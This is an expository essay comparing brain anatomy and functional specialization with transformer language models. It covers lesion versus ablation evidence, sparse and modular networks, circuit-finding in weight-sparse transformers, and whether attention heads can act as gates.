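Cortical areas are in roughly the same places from person to person, and anatomists can recognize many of them without observing any activity. Korbinian Brodmann mapped the cortex in 1909 using differences in the density and layering of cells. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, describes how modern atlases represent such maps statistically, since the borders of an area vary between people but are regular enough to compare. Neuroscientists can therefore identify an area by its cells first and then independently test whether it has a special function.

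The neurons in a transformer's MLP layer are all the same kind of unit, and their order is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the layer's output. Four neurons can appear in 24 equivalent orders, and for 10,000 neurons the number of orders has more than 35,000 digits. Researchers comparing two separately trained models can therefore match neurons only by what the neurons do. The order of the layers, however, does matter. The experts in a mixture-of-experts layer are separate parts, but Seol points out that they usually share one design, so only their learned weights distinguish them.

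Brains also use resources to build and maintain their connections. The research that Béna and Goodman review suggests that the total length of the brain's wiring is close to the minimum, although the brain keeps some long-range connections, presumably because their usefulness justifies the extra resources. In a transformer with 40 layers, every layer adds to a stream that all later layers read. This directly connects 780 pairs of layers, and the path from layer 1 to layer 40 uses no more resources than the path from layer 1 to layer 2.

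Whether two layers communicate depends on their weights. If one component writes only in the direction (1, 0) and another reads only in the direction (0, 1), nothing passes between them. A transformer can have sparse effective wiring that a diagram of its architecture doesn't show. The nearest equivalent in the brain is a communication subspace, which also limits what passes along existing connections.

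### Control, cost and time

The basal ganglia gate information with different neurons from the ones that hold it. In a dense transformer, the task signal and the content are parts of the same vector and can interfere. Most transformers rescale this vector before each layer reads it. Suppose the content alone is (3, 0), which rescales to (1, 0) at length 1. Adding a task signal of (0, 4) gives (3, 4), which has length 5 and rescales to (0.6, 0.8). The task signal has reduced the content component by 40%, from 1 to 0.6, even though the two are at right angles.

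In a real model the task signal is usually a smaller part of the vector, so the loss would be smaller too. But such a loss may be one reason the strongest steering by Ferrando and colleagues made Gemma invent an answer, whereas weaker steering made it decline.

Silent neurons also don't reduce the computation in a dense transformer. An MLP layer with 4,000 neurons and a 1,000-dimensional stream performs about 8 million multiplications per token, however many neurons are active. A brain, by contrast, uses less energy when fewer neurons fire. Routers reduce computation, but only by skipping whole experts.

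The lack of feedback limits when selection can happen. If a task signal at layer 12 selects the wrong fact and layer 30 detects the mistake, the model can't go back and change the selection for that token. A recurrent network can, because the same units run again at the next time step. In a transformer, the task representation has to form while enough layers remain to use it, which fits the finding that function vectors work at early-middle layers and fail at late ones.

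### Strokes and chosen lesions

A double dissociation means something different in an ablated network than in a stroke patient. A stroke kills tissue that shares a blood supply, regardless of what that tissue does. An experimenter ablating a network usually scores every unit for its importance to a task and removes the highest-scoring units, wherever they are.

Take a network of 1,000 units in a row, of which 20 matter only for arithmetic and 20 only for grammar. The two groups can be scattered at random among the others, or each group can sit together. The network computes the same thing either way, but the effects of damage differ:

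| Layout | What is damaged | Arithmetic units lost | Grammar units lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 20 units chosen for arithmetic | 20 | 0 |
| Scattered | 100 neighbouring units | about 2 | about 2 |
| Grouped | 20 units chosen for arithmetic | 20 | 0 |
| Grouped | 100 neighbouring units around the arithmetic group | 20 | 0 |

A double dissociation caused by strokes is evidence that two functions rely on different tissue and that this tissue lies in different places. The same result from ablating chosen units in a network is evidence only that the functions rely on different units. Patients with Varley's pattern of loss therefore provide evidence about the layout of the brain that ablating scattered neurons cannot provide about a language model.

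A dissociation is also easier to find when experimenters choose the lesion, because they can search the whole network for units that produce one. Testing the lesion on something that wasn't used to choose it addresses this problem. Han and colleagues did this by selecting neurons with one task and measuring the damage to other tasks in the same domain.

When two abilities fail together, a lesion chosen by an experimenter is more informative than a stroke. A stroke can impair both abilities merely because the tissue for one lies next to the tissue for the other. This cannot happen when an experimenter removes single neurons that matter for one task. The closest equivalent to a stroke in a transformer is removing a whole MLP block, as Li and Subramani did.

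Precise damage can still mislead researchers about what a part does. Seol recounts a 2017 study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of a microprocessor used in early home computers. They knew every connection among its roughly 3,510 transistors. While the chip ran three video games, they removed transistors and found some whose loss stopped one game but not another. These transistors performed general operations that only some of the games needed, so it would be wrong to call them "Donkey Kong transistors".

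Those transistors were functionally specialized with respect to the three games, but a fourth game that needed the same operation could have removed the dissociation, so the result depends on which tasks the experimenter includes. Comparing 46 tasks, as in Han's study, is safer than comparing two, but it has the same limit. It can show that some neurons matter much more for arithmetic than for grammar without showing that they calculate anything.

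### Modules built in advance

Researchers can build some of the missing anatomy into a network. Béna and Goodman found that two sub-networks specialized only when very few connections joined them, even though each received its own digit. In later experiments, they gave both digits to both sub-networks. The sub-networks then specialized less, and their size mattered most. They divided the work only when each had too few units to recognize both digits.

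The modules also specialized more when they received letters from two different sets instead of digits from the same set, since learning to recognize one set of letters helps less with the other. A transformer's components all read the same stream, so they are more like modules with shared inputs, which are less likely to specialize. This doesn't rule out specialization in language models, since a model that represents more concepts than it has neurons may also be short of capacity, and neurons are far smaller parts than Béna and Goodman's modules.

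Sometimes the modules divided the work in a way the researchers had not intended. When each module had its own output and the network used the more confident one, in many networks one module produced every answer while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman note that this is arguably specialization too, but their measures didn't detect it because the module producing the answers needed information about both digits.

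Specialization also changed within a trial. Modules with many connections between them lost most of their specialization as soon as they exchanged information. When the images were noisy, so that each moment brought more evidence, specialization kept falling. When only one digit had appeared, both modules began to process it. A single measurement at the end of processing would miss these changes, and much of the evidence on language models comes from the last token of a prompt.

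*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* studies a simpler kind of module mathematically and reaches a similar conclusion. Building a network from modules guarantees that it has parts to combine, but not that each part will specialize in something useful.

### Sparse connections and no task cue

In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian penalized connections instead of specifying the modules themselves, so training determined which connections remained. Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 units. It received two binary numbers, a and b, and had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). It gave all five answers at once, through separate groups of output units, so it needed no task cue.

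The researchers estimated how much each weight affected each answer, then scored how concentrated this influence was on particular rules. Without a penalty on the weights, the median scores for the three layers were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277. With a strong penalty that pushes weights to zero, the score for the deepest layer rose to 0.883. The first layer stayed much less specialized, probably because all five rules need similar information about the input. A penalty that shrinks weights without making them zero had a weaker effect, so reducing the number of connections seems to matter more than reducing their size.

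Part of the increase probably follows from the layout of the outputs. The five answers use 35 output units, seven for each rule. A unit in the last hidden layer can affect all five answers when it connects to all 35, but if only one of those connections remains, the unit and every weight leading into it can affect only one answer. The specialization is still real, but a network whose tasks all share one output, like a language model, may not specialize in the same way.

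The subnetworks were also less separate than 0.883 might suggest. Shi and colleagues kept one rule's subnetwork and silenced the other weights. In a related experiment that gave one rule extra emphasis during training, relative accuracy on the subnetwork's own rule exceeded the average for the other rules by at most about 0.19. This somewhat understates the difference, because they scored each binary digit separately and a network that guessed would still get many digits right.

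The researchers also fed the output of the addition subnetwork into the multiplication subnetwork to compute a(a + b). With strong penalties, this matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on that rule. But the researchers chose this route themselves. In normal operation, every subnetwork runs on every input and nothing selects among them, so functional specialization can exist without gating by task. Gating can also exist without specialized parts, since Mante's recurrent network selected between motion and colour without separate sets of units for them.

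### Transformers with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied a much harsher limit to language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, which involved choosing between two next tokens, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task while everything outside it was held at its average activity.

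The circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same performance in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark needs nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

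A small circuit isn't necessarily separate from the rest of the network. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. The others presumably serve other purposes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that in more complex tasks, concepts are often spread over several components that also do other work.

Their best evidence that a circuit describes the real computation is an error it predicted. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, one model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. If each opening bracket contributes 1, the average over ten tokens is 0.2 for a nested list with two brackets and 0.1 for a flat list with one. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens but still has two opening brackets, the average falls to 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat list. The full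 model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

The search for circuits is easier to criticize than the training method because it keeps whatever gives the right answers, which may not be what the original model uses. Béna and Goodman note that even a network with random weights can contain subnetworks that perform well, although they confirmed that their own search worked much better on trained networks.

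A replication of Gao's method with simple English sentences shows that the problem can be serious. The search found a circuit of about 30 components for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The circuit for the sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 components. In one circuit for the sensible task, a head that attended strongly to the name in the original model attended equally to every token. It still worked because the remaining signals were active almost only at names.

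Some circuits also failed where the full model succeeded. In sentences about two people, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by picking the opposite of the second person's gender. Many did, and they gave wrong answers when both people had the same gender, which the full model usually handled correctly. The replication mostly set removed components to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, so Gao and colleagues' circuits may be more faithful. They say that their test is imperfect and that full confidence would need a stricter one.

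*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by studying single weights instead of circuits for single tasks. It reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually, far more than in dense models. This supports the claim that sparse training makes the network itself simpler, but it doesn't show that different tasks use different weights, because one weight can take part in many circuits.

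Sparse models have more brain-like wiring, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, because current hardware gains little from zeros scattered through a matrix. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, so they have begun linking them to dense models. In one test, they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into a dense model's activity, which made the dense model much more likely to close a string with the wrong mark.

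### Giving units a position

Topographic networks add location, the part of anatomy that sparse networks still lack. Each unit has a position on an imaginary sheet, and training either penalizes long connections or rewards similar responses in neighbouring units.

The positions of units don't normally matter, but they do when training penalizes the length of connections. Suppose units A and B are connected, and so are C and D. If the units sit one step apart in a line, in the order A, B, C, D, the two connections have a total length of 2. In the order A, C, B, D, the total is 4, although the network computes exactly the same thing. Training favors the first order only if it penalizes length. Béna and Goodman cite two studies in which networks trained with such a penalty became structurally modular, but both studies needed an additional training technique to get that result.

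Neat maps are weaker evidence when training rewards neighbouring units for responding alike, because this directly encourages clusters. A researcher could also create clusters in an ordinary trained network by sorting its units by what they respond to, without changing its outputs. Topographic networks are more useful for studying damage. Researchers can remove a patch of neighbouring units, as a stroke would, and compare the effect with that of removing units chosen for their importance. This would show how much of the difference between patients and ablated models comes from the shape of the lesion.

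### Do transformers lack an executive gate?

Seol argues that the anatomical difference between brains and transformers is also a functional one. The basal ganglia form a separate circuit, trained by reward, that controls what enters working memory. Self-attention has no equivalent, because it ranks and retrieves earlier tokens in a single operation. A longer context lets a model look up more, but it doesn't select what to keep. On this view, a transformer that performs well on tasks requiring control only approximates control, and a larger one would still lack the mechanism.

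Attention weights also support this argument. A head's weights always add up to 1, so the head has to retrieve something at every token and would make a poor gate, because it can never close.

In practice, an attention head can close by attending to a token that adds little to its output. Suppose a head chooses between the relevant token and one with a score of 4 and a value of zero. If the relevant token's score is 0, it receives 1 / (1 + e⁴), or about 2%, of the attention, and the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If its score rises to 8, it receives about 98%. The second head in Gao's bracket circuit works much like this, producing almost no output in flat lists and becoming active in nested ones.

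Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, tested more directly whether attention can learn to gate memory. They adapted a task that neuroscientists had designed to require gating. The model had to track two registers, each containing one symbol. At each step it received a symbol and a register and had to indicate whether the symbol matched the one in that register. An instruction then determined whether the new symbol replaced the old one ("store") or not ("ignore").

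The transformer had only two layers with two attention heads each, and no MLPs. It answered every test question correctly, while the best shortcut tested would have scored 80%. The first layer gathered each step's instruction, register and symbol at one position. In the second layer, the keys at these positions controlled what the model could retrieve later. Steps marked "store" received 86.8% of the attention, and steps marked "ignore" received 0.4%.

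When Traylor and colleagues replaced a stored step's keys with those it would have had under "ignore", or with those for the other register, attention moved away from that step in every case. The query at the current step determined which register the model read. They therefore compare the keys to the brain's gate for entering memory and the queries to its gate for reading from memory.

This refutes the claim that attention can't implement such gates. It doesn't show that large language models use them, because the researchers trained this small network only on gating. The evidence from larger models is that researchers could change a control signal without changing the content, using the filter heads in Llama and the layer-12 edit in Gemma and Qwen. The control signal in these models can therefore be separated from the content, although no separate component carries it.

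Seol is right about two differences. First, a transformer's weights are fixed while it runs, so it doesn't learn from reward as the basal ganglia do through dopamine. Training can shape its gates beforehand, but after that they can adjust to success or failure only through what is in the model's context. Second, an ignored item stays in the transformer's memory. Its keys make it hard to reach, but a different query could still retrieve it, whereas a closed gate in the brain keeps the item out of working memory altogether. Traylor and colleagues add that transformers don't have the limits of human working memory, so a model may have less need to gate what it stores.

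### Which inferences carry over from brains

Researchers can infer functional specialization from damage in trained networks much as they do in brains, but they can't locate the specialized function more precisely than a whole layer, head or expert. They also can't infer specialization from a network's structure, an inference that was unreliable even in Béna and Goodman's two-module networks.

Accounts of gating still apply without the anatomy if they describe how one signal changes the effect of another. Miller and Cohen's bias signal, for example, moves units to a steeper part of their response curve, which can happen in any network with suitable nonlinear units, wherever those units are. The assumption that selection requires a dedicated selector doesn't hold, because in a transformer the selecting signal can be a direction in the residual stream that many attention heads read.

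Explanations of why brains specialize are harder to transfer. If dense transformers divide language from formal reasoning without any pressure to save wiring or energy, those pressures aren't necessary for such a division, but they could still be why the brain has one. The models also learn from text people wrote, so some of the similarity may come from how human thought organizes that text.
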